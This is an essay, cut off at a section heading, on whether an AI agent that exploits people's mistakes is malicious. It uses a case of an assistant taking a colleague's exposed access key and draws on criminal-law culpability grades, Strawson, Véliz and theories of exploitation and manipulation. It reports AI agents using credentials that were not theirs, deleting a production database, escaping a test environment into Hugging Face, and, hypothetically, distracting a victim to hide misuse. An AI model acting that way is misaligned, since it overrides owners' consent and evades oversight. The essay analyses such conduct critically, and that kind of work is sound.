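# Whether an AI that exploits human carelessness is malicious, and how intent bears on judging harm

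## Accident, carelessness, exploitation and malice

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks for someone with little supervision. As it reads files, runs commands, fills in forms and sends messages, it comes across other people's mistakes, such as a password in a shared document, a price with a missing digit, or an account that nobody locked. Sometimes the agent makes use of a mistake, and the person who made it loses something. "Accident" seems the wrong word, since the agent took the step because it helped with the task. "Malice" also seems wrong, or at least too strong, since the agent may have had no ill will toward that person.

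Lawyers and moral philosophers have long disagreed about whether a person who profits from another's mistake acts maliciously. They also disagree about whether the question needs asking, since one can condemn conduct without knowing the person's state of mind. Machines add a further difficulty because people also dispute whether they have mental states at all.

### Dana's key

Dana keeps her work files in a storage account, which opens with a private access key (a long string of characters that works like a password). One day she carelessly leaves the key in a folder that the whole office shares. A colleague has given an AI assistant a data job to do, and with Dana's key the assistant could finish it. By the evening some of Dana's files are gone. It could have happened in at least seven ways:

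1. A software fault deletes the files. The assistant never touches the key.
2. The assistant uses the key, having reasonably taken it to be for common use. (Say the folder has the title "team logins".)
3. The assistant takes the key to be for common use, but it should have checked and did not.
4. The assistant sees that the key may be private and uses it anyway.
5. The assistant knows that the key is private and uses it because that finishes the task.
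6. The assistant knows that the key is private, uses it, and sends Dana a stream of trivial questions so that she does not notice.
7. The assistant wants Dana harmed, and uses the key to harm her.

"Sees", "knows" and "wants" are verbs we would use for a human assistant doing the same work. Whether they are ever literally true of a machine is a separate dispute.

Dana loses the same files in every case, and her carelessness is the same in all of them except the software fault, where the key plays no part. The cases differ in what the assistant believed about the key, what it was trying to achieve, and what it did to keep Dana from finding out.

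### Four states of mind

The usual vocabulary for such differences comes from American criminal law. Section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state statutes, sets out four grades of culpability. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that the number was limited to four to get legislatures to drop broader terms such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which have no fixed meaning. The New Jersey Revised Statutes' *General requirements of culpability* (2022) follows the template's wording very closely.

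The lowest grade is negligence. A negligent person should be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk but is not, and the failure has to be a gross departure from the care that a reasonable person would take. The assistant that should have checked is negligent if the lapse was serious enough. A reckless person consciously disregards such a risk, as the assistant does when it sees that the key may be private and goes ahead anyway. Knowledge means being aware of a fact or, where the law is concerned with a result, being aware that the result is practically certain. Purpose, the highest grade, means consciously aiming for the result. The code defines "intentionally" as "purposely", which is narrower than much everyday use.

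Two of the seven versions fall below the scale. The software fault involves no act by the assistant, and the code requires a voluntary act before state of mind becomes relevant. The assistant that reasonably believed the key was common property did act, but under section 2.04 a mistake of fact is a defence if it rules out the state of mind the offence requires, and a reasonable mistake rules out even negligence.

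Two further rules in section 2.02 bear on Dana's case. The first is that where the law requires knowledge of a fact, awareness of a high probability that the fact holds is enough, unless the person actually believes that it does not. An assistant that reads the file name "dana-personal" and carries on without looking further would therefore count as knowing that the key is private. The second is that the code applies its mental-state requirements to each element of an offence separately. Here, the fact that the key is private is a circumstance, and Dana's loss of files is a result. An assistant can be fully aware of the circumstance whether it has no idea that the loss will follow, thinks it likely or is certain of it, so the statement that it "knew the key was private" fits all three cases. People who disagree about whether an agent knew what it was doing may have different elements in mind.

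A real incident comes close to the version in which the assistant knows. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported on its internal trials of Claude Opus 4.6, since superseded. A user had asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but the model was not logged in. Instead of asking the user to log in, it searched for and used an access token that someone had misplaced on one of the company's systems. By Anthropic's account, the model knew the token was someone else's. Anthropic called the behaviour irresponsible and wrote more broadly of "reckless measures to complete tasks". Under the code's definitions, "reckless" is too low a grade for the circumstance if the model did know the token was someone else's, but it may still be the right grade for any harm that could have followed.

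### Means, side effects and mistakes

The four grades leave out a distinction that matters a good deal in moral philosophy. A means is something that a plan needs in order to work. A side effect is something the agent foresees but the plan could do without. Suppose the assistant's job writes its output into Dana's account and in doing so overwrites some older files of hers. The job would have gone just as well if those files had never existed, so the loss is a side effect. Now suppose that the account is full and the assistant deletes her files to make room. The plan needs the deletion, which makes it a means. The assistant then deletes the files on purpose, and still without a trace of spite. (The doctrine of double effect, which treats harm as a means as harder to justify than the same harm as a side effect, depends on this line.)

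Dana's mistake is a means in either case, because the plan depends on the exposed key, and the key would not have been exposed if Dana had been paying attention. Exploiting a mistake can therefore be defined as using another person's error to get something that one would not get if that person were attentive and informed. This definition is broad because it covers any gain that depends on the error, whatever the agent's state of mind. Even the assistant that innocently believes the key is common property exploits Dana's error, without knowing that Dana has made one.

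The person harmed may also be someone other than the person who was careless. In August 2026 the security firm Aikido tested an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 against a simulated gym's booking system that lacked some of its checks. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw*, the agent got around the limit on how early users can book in nine of ten runs, and in two runs it also cancelled another (synthetic) user's reservation. In a real gym, that user would have lost a booking because the developer was careless. Dana, by contrast, is harmed by her own carelessness, which tempts people to say she deserved it.

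In most of the versions, the assistant finds a mistake that Dana has already made. When it distracts her, it also prolongs the mistake. Inducing an error means causing or prolonging the error that one uses. This is often more sinister than finding an error, but it does not require purpose. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes what American road safety investigators call automation complacency, in which drivers of partly automated cars come to trust the system too much and stop watching the road. The investigators attributed this at least partly to poor design choices by the manufacturers, and they found many crashes in which the system had handed control back less than one second before impact. The design helped to produce the inattention, but it does not follow that any designer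 wanted inattentive drivers.

### Two senses of malice

In ordinary speech, malice means wanting another person to be harmed, for its own sake or out of hatred or spite. Lawyers have often used the word differently, and the standard English authority is the Court of Criminal Appeal's *Regina v. Cunningham* (1957). Cunningham, who was short of money, tore the gas meter off the wall in the cellar of an empty house, took eight shillings from it and threw the meter away. He did not turn off the gas, although there was a stop tap within two feet of the meter. Gas seeped through a loose rubble wall into the house next door and partly asphyxiated Sarah Wade, who was asleep in her bedroom. A jury convicted him under a statute that made it a felony to "unlawfully and maliciously" cause a person to take a noxious thing so as to endanger life.

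The trial judge had told the jury that "malicious" meant wicked, something a man "has no business to do and perfectly well knows it". The appeal court held that he was wrong and quashed the conviction. It held that malice in a statutory crime requires either an actual intention to do the particular kind of harm that was done, or foresight that this kind of harm might occur and a decision to run the risk. Ill will towards the victim is not required. The University of Minnesota Law Library's *Regina v. Cunningham* puts legal malice closer to recklessness than to ill will, which seems right. The summary also says that Cunningham did not recognise the danger and so did not act with malice. The judges held only that the jury should have had the chance to decide whether he foresaw it, and that they could not be sure the jury would have convicted.

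Under the ruling, malice does not require spite, but wickedness about one thing does not count as malice about another. Cunningham knew he was stealing, but that did not make him malicious about the gas. The court relied in part on an older case, Faulkner's, in which a sailor stealing rum from the hold lit a match to see by and burned the ship. The appeal judges in that case also refused to treat the intention to steal as malice in the burning.

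Whether Dana's assistant is malicious therefore depends on which sense of the word is used, as the table shows. In the versions where the assistant thinks the key is for common use, it is assumed to foresee no loss to anyone.

| What happens | State of mind about the key being private | Malice as ill will? | Malice as in *Cunningham*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software fault | None | No | No |
| Reasonable mistake | None | No | No |
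| Should have checked | Negligence | No | No |
| Sees that it may be private | Recklessness | No | Yes, if it foresaw that Dana might lose files |
| Knows that it is private | Knowledge | No | Yes, if it foresaw that Dana might lose files |
| Distracts Dana | Knowledge | No | Yes, if it foresaw the loss, as the distraction suggests |
| Wants Dana harmed | Knowledge, with purpose as to the harm | Yes | Yes |

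If malice means ill will, the assistant is malicious in only one of the seven versions. In the legal sense, it can be malicious in four, though in three of those the answer depends on what it foresaw about Dana's files, which is separate from what it knew about her key. If malicious means "wicked", as the trial judge said, an assistant that knows it has no business using the key is malicious whatever it foresaw. The appeal court rejected that reading of the statute, but people who call such an assistant malicious in conversation may well mean something like it.

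The legal sense of malice is also a limited guide, because *Cunningham* settled what "maliciously" meant in English criminal statutes, for human defendants, and applying that meaning to a machine is an analogy.

### Accident or misuse

People who study harm from AI have mostly sorted it differently, by whether it was intended. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, observed that analysts had concentrated on intentional misuse and accidental system failure, and that some dangers, such as AI unsettling nuclear deterrence, fit neither. Hoffmann's report makes the same split in more detail. She drew six "mechanisms of harm" from more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, and then checked them against a random sample of 200. The three intentional mechanisms are systems designed to do harm, misuse of systems not designed for harm,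 and attacks on AI systems. The three unintentional ones are failures of the AI, failures of the people overseeing it, and "integration harm", where a system works as it should in a setting that does not suit it.

In this scheme, only humans have intentions. Harm by design requires a developer, and usually a user, who means harm. Misuse requires a user who means harm, and an attack requires an attacker. Nobody in Dana's office meant harm, since the colleague just wanted a data job done. The case therefore counts as unintentional, presumably as an AI failure, a category that covers errors, malfunctions, falling performance and biased output. But if the assistant knew the key was private and used it to finish the job, very little malfunctioned in the usual sense. It found the key, worked out what it could be used for, and completed the task. A more capable assistant could do the same thing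 more often.

Hoffmann's scheme classifies harm by human intent, which is reasonable for her purpose of working out which people a preventive measure should target. She concedes that intent is a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard in the middle, and that she classifies doubtful cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. But her spectrum covers only the intent of developers and deployers, and leaves out what the AI system itself registered about the person whose mistake it used.

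The gap shows in reports of real events. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company that runs software for car rental firms. The machine-written entry in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) says the agent "mistakenly" deleted the data, but later attributes the harm to its "autonomous decision" to delete. According to a trade report reproduced by the AI Incident Database (2026), the agent ran into a credential problem during a routine task, decided to solve it by deleting a storage volume, searched the code for a way to do so, and found an access token in a file unrelated to its work. The deletion may well have been a mistake, in that the agent misjudged what else would be deleted with the volume. But going through the files for a token and then using it was hardly the same kind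 of mistake.

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objected to the split for a different reason, that most of the existential risk from AI is "structural", as with climate change. He also wrote that he expects irresponsible, reckless and negligent deployment, and his complaint is that "accident" lets careless developers off too lightly. The forum post *Proposal* recommends instead that people call the danger from an AI with the wrong goals a type of accident risk. One commenter agreed, on the grounds that nobody intends the outcome. Both positions are about what the humans did or intended. The second has the strange implication that what happened to Dana is an accident, because no person meant it, even in the version where the assistant wants her harmed.

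### Three views

On one view, malice requires ill will, so an assistant that uses Dana's key only because the task calls for it is not malicious, however badly it has behaved. On another, knowingly using a person's mistake against their interests is malicious even without spite, though spite would make it worse. On a third view, we should judge the conduct without considering intent, either by whether a reasonable agent would have used the key or by what using it did to Dana.

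## The view that malice requires ill will

On the first view, Dana's assistant is malicious only if it sets out to harm her. In the other versions it may be careless, unreliable or dangerous, and her employer may have good reason to switch it off. People who hold this view do not have to play down the harm, since something without malice, such as a river in flood, can be more dangerous than most criminals.

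### What an injury expresses

In *Freedom and Resentment*, a lecture on free will and blame, the British philosopher P. F. Strawson (1963) noted that if someone treads on his hand, the pain may be just as bad when the person was trying to help him as when the person acted out of contempt or a wish to injure him. But only the contempt or the wish to injure produces a certain kind of resentment, because resentment responds to the attitude that an injury expresses. When the victim is someone else, we feel indignation, which Strawson treated as resentment on another person's behalf.

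Strawson then sorted excuses into two kinds. Some concern the act: he didn't know, he was pushed, it was the only way. If we accept one of these, we can still demand goodwill from the person, but we no longer think the injury showed a lack of it. Other excuses concern the person: he is only a child, or he is so ill that he does not live in the real world. If we accept one of these, we stop making that demand and take up what Strawson called the objective attitude, in which the person becomes someone to manage, treat or train. We can still fight him or talk to him, but we can't quarrel or reason with him. Strawson said much the same about anyone who has no moral sense.

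Strawson was writing about whether blame makes sense if determinism is true, and his examples are all human, but his two kinds of excuse fit Dana's case well. An assistant that reasonably took the key to be for common use has an excuse about the act. An assistant that knew the key was private has no such excuse, because it could have asked. Someone defending that second assistant against the charge of malice could say that its attitude to Dana was perhaps only indifference, which falls short of ill will. Or they could say that it has no attitude to Dana at all and so, like the small child, is the wrong sort of thing to expect goodwill from. The second defence is stronger, because an agent with no attitude to its victim cannot express a bad one.

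### Whether a machine has any attitude to express

A zombie, in philosophy, is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that such a being could not be a moral agent, meaning one answerable for what it does. Her argument starts from sentience, which she defines as the capacity to feel at least pleasure and pain. A being that has never felt either does not understand what it is to hurt someone. Nothing matters to it, so its "values" are just a weighted list. If a robot offers to carry someone's shopping, it is only following an instruction, and the person's aching arms give it no reason to help. Such a being cannot act for moral reasons, so it cannot deserve praise or blame, and it can have neither goodwill nor ill will. Véliz thinks algorithms are in this position because there is too little evidence that they feel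 anything.

One of Véliz's examples resembles the exploitation of carelessness. Some American for-profit colleges charge high fees for diplomas of little value, and use algorithms to find customers in the poorest postal codes who have clicked on adverts for payday loans. A person doing that job might wonder whether it was right to prey on such people, and might resign, but an algorithm can't do either. Véliz thinks the victims should seek redress from the people who designed the algorithm, deployed it and should have supervised it.

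If she is right, the last version of Dana's case could not literally happen, because an assistant that feels nothing cannot want Dana harmed. It could have harming Dana as a goal, but any malice would then be that of the people who gave it that goal.

Parts of Véliz's argument are dated. She wrote that you cannot persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it. People now regularly give language models reasons, and the models often change what they do as a result. Véliz considered the objection that anything that behaves like a moral agent is one. She answered that a machine follows proxies for morality and will go wrong where the proxies do. If its rule is never to make people cry, for instance, it will refuse to vaccinate children, and no list of exceptions will cover every case. Her answer is a good objection to systems that run on lists of rules, but it is not obvious that language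 models do.

Véliz's argument therefore depends mostly on sentience. She borrows the philosopher Nomy Arpaly's definition of ill will as responsiveness to "sinister reasons", which does not mention feeling. Véliz herself adds that only a being that feels can respond to reasons at all. She also puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that machines are sentient. That seems fair, but her conclusion about machines then rests on a lack of evidence and could change if evidence turned up.

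An AI can also be judged dangerous but not malicious on the grounds that it doesn't understand that it is cheating. In *When AIs Start Hacking* (April 2021), the security writer Bruce Schneier predicted that AI systems would find and exploit loopholes in tax codes and markets, and said that he was not assuming "evil intent". He compared them with the Volkswagen engineers who programmed cars to detect emissions tests and behave differently during one. He thought that an AI, unlike a human, could write such software without understanding that it was a cheat, because it "won't have a conception of the box" that it was thinking outside.

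The systems of 2021 plausibly had no idea there was a rule. But ignorance of a rule is only an excuse for the act, and it no longer holds once a system knows the rule, as Anthropic said its model did when it used the misplaced access token. Véliz's argument still applies in such cases, because on her account a system could register every fact about whose token it was and still have no attitude toward the owner.

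### Who the word "rogue" protects

People who resist talk of malicious machines often also have a practical worry that it draws attention away from the humans who set the system up. Véliz warned that treating algorithms as moral agents would let those humans "off the hook" and so encourage reckless design.

The worry became topical in July 2026, when OpenAI said its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to KIOS's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, thought describing the models as acting on their own made OpenAI look less responsible than it was. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he said. OpenAI had reduced the models' guardrails for the test, and its instructions called for "complex attack paths".

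James Lewis put the point more bluntly in an article for CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis: "Machines don't have intent. They have instructions." He observed that nobody says a Tesla "went rogue" when it fails to recognise a stop sign, and argued that blaming a rogue AI is a way for developers to deny responsibility. He would rather see such a failure described as "company accidentally miscodes AI tool".

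Cools and Lewis are right that a company can use the word "rogue" to avoid blame. It can use "accidentally" the same way, and Krueger made much the same complaint about "accident". But a worry about the effects of a description is only a reason to be careful about calling a machine malicious, and has no bearing on whether the machine is malicious.

Blaming the machine doesn't reduce the company's share of the blame. If a bank manager leaves the vault open and a thief walks in, both are at fault, and calling the thief malicious doesn't excuse the manager. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown's CSET, was struck by how little direction the models had needed. KIOS reports that he compared the test to telling a student to be as bad as possible, locking the room, leaving for the weekend, and returning to find that the student has got out. The teacher in that comparison bears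 much of the blame, but the student still decided where to go.

Lewis's standard for intent is also too strict. He says a machine would have to decide independently to act in its own interests, and that this has never happened. But an accountant who falsifies the books because his employer told him to still intends to falsify them, even though he is serving someone else's interests.

### Understanding without caring

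In the early 2010s, some sceptics about the dangers of AI argued that any system clever enough to be a threat would understand what people wanted from it and would therefore do it. The reply was that understanding a wish does not make anyone care about it. A genie that grants a wish in some horrible way may be neither stupid nor cruel, though we tend to suppose it is one or the other. It may understand the wish perfectly and give it no weight because its goal is something else.

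The forum discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* briefly describes a scenario as Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, pictures it. A superintelligent AI has the goal of making humans happy, and puts them all on a dopamine drip. When people protest, the AI understands them and recognises that its programmers now regard the goal as a mistake. It continues anyway, because its programmers didn't make it want what they want.

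The genie example supports the ill-will view in one way, because the genie does terrible harm without hatred. But the genie cannot plead ignorance. Schneier's AI does not know that a request has unstated limits, while the genie knows exactly what they are, so the genie hardly seems the more innocent of the two.

In the story, programmers write out the system's goals by hand. Language models are not built that way, so the story is poor evidence of how likely such a system is. But however a system is built, it can understand what people want without caring about it. An assistant that knows Dana's key is private can probably also predict that she would object. In the version where it just uses the key, that prediction doesn't affect what it does. When it sends her trivial questions to keep her from noticing, it treats her likely objection as an obstacle and works around it. That still need not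 be ill will, but the claim that the assistant has no attitude to Dana at all is much harder to defend.

### Indifference

Suppose a human colleague had used Dana's key, knowing it was hers, foreseeing that she might lose her files and not minding. He has nothing against her, but few people would think that excuses him. Strawson also thought people could be resented for more than ill will. In his example of the trodden hand, he lists "contemptuous disregard" alongside the wish to injure as a cause of resentment, and he later describes resentment as a reaction to "injury or indifference". We demand some regard from other people, and someone who gives us no thought fails to meet that demand, as an enemy does. Strawson's account is therefore hard to use in support of the view that only ill will counts.

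The law sometimes supports his view. Under the Model Penal Code, a purposeful killing is murder, and so is a reckless killing in circumstances that show extreme indifference to the value of human life.

The philosopher Lillehammer notes that people sometimes call indifference a virtue, though more often a vice, and he thinks much depends on how the indifferent person is related to the thing in question. A judge ought to be indifferent to which party is richer, but Dana's colleague has no such reason to be indifferent to her files.

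People who hold this view can accept most of this. They can agree that the colleague is callous and that callousness may be nearly as bad as malice, but still want separate words for the two. But if Dana's assistant is also callous, clearing it of malice hardly makes it less blameworthy. So they add that indifference is a fault only in a being capable of concern. We blame the colleague because he could have considered Dana and did not. We don't call a stone callous for falling on her foot, because it is incapable of considering her.

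Philosophers have tested this reply on psychopaths, whom they define for the purpose as rational people who cannot see another person's pain as a reason not to cause it. Talbert (2021), in *Psychopaths and Symmetry*, sets out the main positions. Nelkin defends the reply, arguing that a psychopath lacks respect for other people but does not disrespect them, and that only disrespect deserves serious blame. She imagines a psychopath who happens to enjoy watching people have a good time. She says we would not call him kind, because he does nothing for their sake, and that by the same reasoning the ordinary psychopath is not cruel.

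She also uses Gary Watson's example of Psychlops, a creature whose only practical thoughts are about what tastes good. If it eats you, its action implies that your death does not matter, but in Watson's words it is "too simple a creature to be malicious, as distinct from ferocious". Watson does not extend this to psychopaths. He thinks they really are cruel, because they live among us as colleagues and relatives and can set themselves against other people's aims. But he denies that we can hold them to account for their cruelty, since they cannot grasp a moral demand. If it makes sense to call someone cruel but not accountable, a machine might be malicious without being to blame.

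Talbert rejects the reply altogether. He imagines two people who each knowingly injure you to get what they want, without considering whether this is justified. One could have seen that it was wrong; the other, a psychopath, could not. Both know what they are doing and have the same motives, and Talbert does not see why you may resent only the first, who never used his ability to see the wrong. He argues that each has in effect judged that your pain is no reason to stop, and that this judgement is enough to warrant resentment.

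Talbert's argument is about human beings and relies on how much psychopaths have in common with other people. It is unclear whether it extends to Dana's assistant. The assistant reads messages, weighs options and can keep a person busy with questions, so it is far more capable than Psychlops. But if Véliz is right, it has no feelings at all, while psychopaths have some.

The reply also depends on the system's capabilities, which can change. Developers train assistants to consider people other than the user. An assistant that usually asks before using someone else's password has, at least in its behaviour, the capacity for concern that Psychlops lacks. If it one day uses Dana's key without asking, it looks rather like the colleague who could have considered her and did not. Anyone who still wants to excuse its indifference will have to argue that real concern involves feeling something, which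 brings the argument back to sentience.

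## The view that knowingly using a mistake is enough

On the second view, an assistant that knew Dana had made a mistake and used it against her acted with malice, or with something about as bad. Whether the assistant can feel anything matters much less.

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) describes a swindler who pretends to be a police officer investigating a dishonest bank teller, asks a woman to help by withdrawing her life savings, and takes the money. He may have nothing against her. He might have been just as happy to rob someone else, and happier still to get the money without anyone losing it. Few of us would count that in his favour. Most people who live off other people's errors are probably like him, so a definition of malice that requires ill will excludes nearly all of them.

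It can be wrong to profit from someone's mistake even if, unlike a swindler, one did not cause it. Pogge (2005), in *Is it morally wrong to profit from other people's mistakes or stupidity?*, gives the example of keeping a large sum that someone has dropped rather than trying to return it.

People who hold this view think the wrong lies in treating another person's error as an opportunity. Anyone who wants to use Dana's account would normally have to ask her. Her mistake makes asking unnecessary, and an assistant that knows it is a mistake also knows that she has not agreed. Her carelessness does the job that her permission should have done. This requires no hatred and arguably no feelings, only the ability to tell a mistake from an invitation. It also explains why the assistant that reasonably took the key to be for common use is innocent, since it thought it had permission. (Warren Quinn's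 work on when harm is permissible also gives special weight to using people.)

### Three accounts of exploitation

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), most philosophers agree that to exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them, but disagree about what makes an advantage unfair.

Alan Wertheimer approached this through prices in work published in 1996. If a trader charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water that saves her life, she is better off for the deal, yet he seems to have exploited her. Wertheimer held that a fair price is what something would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market, where neither side lacks information or is under undue pressure. At that price, neither side takes special unfair advantage of the other's vulnerabilities or decision-making capacity.

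Applying this test to Dana depends on what she would have agreed to if she had known what was going on. She might have refused, or she might have made a backup and then lent her colleague access. The actual outcome was much worse for her than either. By this test, the assistant that simply uses the key takes unfair advantage of a vulnerability, and the one that also distracts her with trivial questions interferes with her capacity to decide as well.

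Wertheimer's test fits this case a little awkwardly, because it is about deals and Dana never made one. The encyclopedia treats harmful exploitation without consent as the less puzzling kind, since it usually involves fraud or coercion, which are familiar wrongs. One could similarly say that the assistant just took what it had no right to take, and that the word "exploit" adds nothing. The word adds more when the victim agrees to something, as when a shopkeeper sells a camera for a tenth of its price because a digit is missing from the label.

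Robert Goodin (1987) based his account on a duty to protect the vulnerable. He defined exploitation as "playing for advantage in situations where it is inappropriate to do so", and held that the duty applies however the person came to be vulnerable. On his account, it makes no difference that Dana left the key out herself. *Exploitation and Disadvantage* (2015) objects that such duties create a moral hazard, because people can take risks knowing that others will have to hold back.

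Goodin also set out four conditions of dependency, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes: the relationship is lopsided, the weaker party needs something, she depends on one particular party for it, and that party can supply or withhold it at will. Dana's case meets most of them. Once the assistant has the key, it can do as it likes with files she needs, and she can't stop it until she notices. The third condition is doubtful, because anyone in the office could have opened the folder. That condition fits better when the assistant distracts her, because the assistant then also has some control over whether she finds out in time.

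Joel Feinberg's analysis (1988) is the broadest. He thought that in all exploitation one person gains by using some characteristic of another, and that this can be morally unsavoury even if the other person is unharmed and fully consents. The assistant that distracts Dana fits this easily, because it uses her limited attention and her willingness to answer a colleague's questions. The assistant that just picks up the key is a less clear case. One could say that it uses her carelessness, or that it uses only a string of characters she left behind and never deals with her.

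The accounts also differ if the assistant used the key and no files were lost. Feinberg could still call this exploitation, because he did not require harm or think that the exploiter's gain has to come at the victim's expense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy disagrees with him on the second point, because the victim always ends up worse off than she would have been under fair treatment, even if she is better off than before. By that reasoning, Dana lost the chance to say no or set terms, even though her files are intact. This seems right, though it is a much smaller loss than losing the files.

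An assistant can fit Allen Buchanan's definition of exploitation even though its user, not the assistant, gains from a finished data job. Exploiters are supposed to gain, but his definition covers using someone for one's own advantage "or for the sake of one's own ends", and finishing a task can be an end. A lawyer on a fixed fee who cheats a widow for a client has still exploited her, even though the lawyer earns nothing extra.

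Benjamin Ferguson (2020) argued that knowledge matters because calling someone an exploiter blames him. Unfair transactions are so common, he said, that most of the time nobody can tell which side is gaining too much, so nobody is to blame. He therefore added a second condition, that the exploiter believes, or ought to have believed, that his gain wrongs the other person. "Ought to have believed" covers slaveholders who had convinced themselves that races formed a natural hierarchy, and who surely exploited the people they enslaved. It would also cover the assistant that should have checked whose key it was. Anyone who requires actual knowledge has to excuse that assistant and find another way to condemn the slaveholders.

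### Finding a mistake and inducing one

Manipulation is a narrower idea than exploitation. Noggle defined it in 1996 as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. In his view, beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what the person thinks there is most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. He adds in a footnote that trying to make someone fall further short of these ideals is enough, since few of us meet them.

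One of Noggle's examples is very close to Dana's case. A manipulator can flood a person's attention with so much irrelevant information that she cannot concentrate on what is relevant. The assistant does this to Dana by sending her trivial questions, making sure that she keeps failing to think about her key.

The assistant that finds the key and uses it without contacting Dana exploits her mistake but does not manipulate her. Noggle's *Manipulation in Politics* (2021) describes manipulation as getting a person to do something she was not initially inclined to do, and nobody got Dana to leave her key in the folder. Noggle also counts deliberately omitting relevant facts as manipulation, as when a charity does not mention how much of each donation goes on salaries. So the assistant would manipulate Dana if she asked whether anyone had been in her account and it replied only with a true remark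 about the office's password policy.

The philosopher Massimo Renzo has a better explanation than Robert Noggle of why inducing a mistake is worse than finding one. He thinks a manipulator turns a person's own ability to act on reasons against her, a view set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). Dana answers the assistant's questions because she is a helpful colleague, and her helpfulness keeps her from protecting her files. Noggle's 2025 book *Manipulation* argues that all ordinary manipulation induces mistakes, and that it is bad because mistakes are bad. That seems to underrate what happens to Dana. Spending a morning on pointless questions is a small mistake, and it is bad mostly because of how the assistant uses it.

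Noggle's 1996 definition requires an intention to lead someone astray by the manipulator's own standards, but not ill will. If the assistant sincerely thought its questions were important, it would not be manipulating Dana, just as a person who says something false but believes it is not lying. The philosophers Marcia Baron and Michael Klenk require less. Baron thinks it is enough to aim at getting someone to do what one wants while being reckless about how. Klenk thinks it is enough to disregard whether one's method shows the person any reasons. On both views, an assistant would be manipulative if it had picked up the habit of sending people long lists of questions because they then objected less, even if it had no plan to mislead anyone.

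### Chess, poker, bargaining and journalism

Chess players routinely use each other's mistakes knowingly. They look for oversights, set traps to produce them, and don't warn their opponents. Poker players do the same for money. Few people expect a book collector who spots a valuable first edition in a box of cheap paperbacks to tell the stallholder. A journalist who receives a government report in which someone forgot to black out a paragraph will read that paragraph and may well print it. If knowingly using a mistake were enough for malice, all of these people would be malicious. So Dana's case must involve something wrong beyond knowingly using a mistake.

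The usual reply is that the chess players have agreed to play. Pogge says that in a competitive game, where everyone understands that profiting from errors is part of it, players may even trick an opponent into a mistake and then exploit it. But he adds three conditions:

- The exploiter has to keep to the rules. A chess player may not offer his opponent a sleeping pill in the hope that she takes it for a mint.
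- The opponent must have entered freely, without being lured in by someone who pretends to be a poor player.
- The rules themselves must be morally acceptable, which those of duelling are not.

Dana has not agreed to let anyone take unguarded keys. A company, by contrast, may hire security testers to find and use its employees' mistakes, within limits it sets in advance. When OpenAI's models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, they used methods that were acceptable inside the test against a company that had not agreed to be part of it.

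Pogge extends his view of games to competition among firms and states, where it is harder to accept. Firms compete under rules, but the rules are vaguer than those of chess, and many of the people affected never chose to take part.

Bargaining is also difficult, because buyers and sellers agree to deal with each other without agreeing on which errors are fair to use. In Wertheimer's ideal market, there are no differences in information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as too strict, since information takes effort to acquire and people may fairly profit from having it. That would excuse the book collector, who worked to learn about first editions, while the stallholder chose to price books without doing so. It doesn't obviously excuse the person who buys the camera with a digit missing from its label, because the shopkeeper made no judgement about what the camera was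 worth and the buyer needed no skill to notice the slip. Many cases will fall between these two, and contract law has its own rules about known mistakes.

The stakes matter too. Pogge thinks it is fine to keep change left in a payphone but not a large sum that someone has dropped. In the encyclopedia's examples, a person who forgot her lunch has no complaint if she has to pay more for a sandwich, but many would say that a rescuer who demands $100,000 from a drowning woman takes unfair advantage of her. Locke wrote that it is unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that usually sells for £100. But people lose fortunes at poker without being wronged, so high stakes seem to count mainly when the loser did not freely accept the risk.

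Another reply is that only some people owe each other care. A chess player has no duty to help his opponent with her position, but he should stop playing and get help if she falls ill at the board. Goodin treats this as central, because playing for advantage becomes inappropriate when the other person cannot protect herself.

Using a mistake in journalism needs a different defence from using one in chess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes manipulation that is acceptable because there is nothing wrong with it, such as trickery in games, from manipulation that is acceptable because a stronger reason outweighs the wrong, as when an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Even then, the interrogator should use a more honest method if one would work. The same distinction applies to using mistakes. The official who forgot to black out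 the paragraph had not agreed to a contest with the press, so the justification for printing it is that the public ought to know what it says. The journalist should ask for the facts if she could get them that way, and she has no excuse for printing the paragraph if it contains only an employee's home address.

So the view needs to be qualified: it is wrong to knowingly use a person's mistake against her interests unless she has freely accepted that risk or there is a strong enough reason to override her interests. Knowledge still matters on this qualified view, though a critic might say that consent and fairness now explain all of our judgments. They explain most of them, but not why we blame the assistant that knew the key was private and excuse the one that had good reason to think it was shared, since both used the key without Dana's consent.

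### Users and third parties

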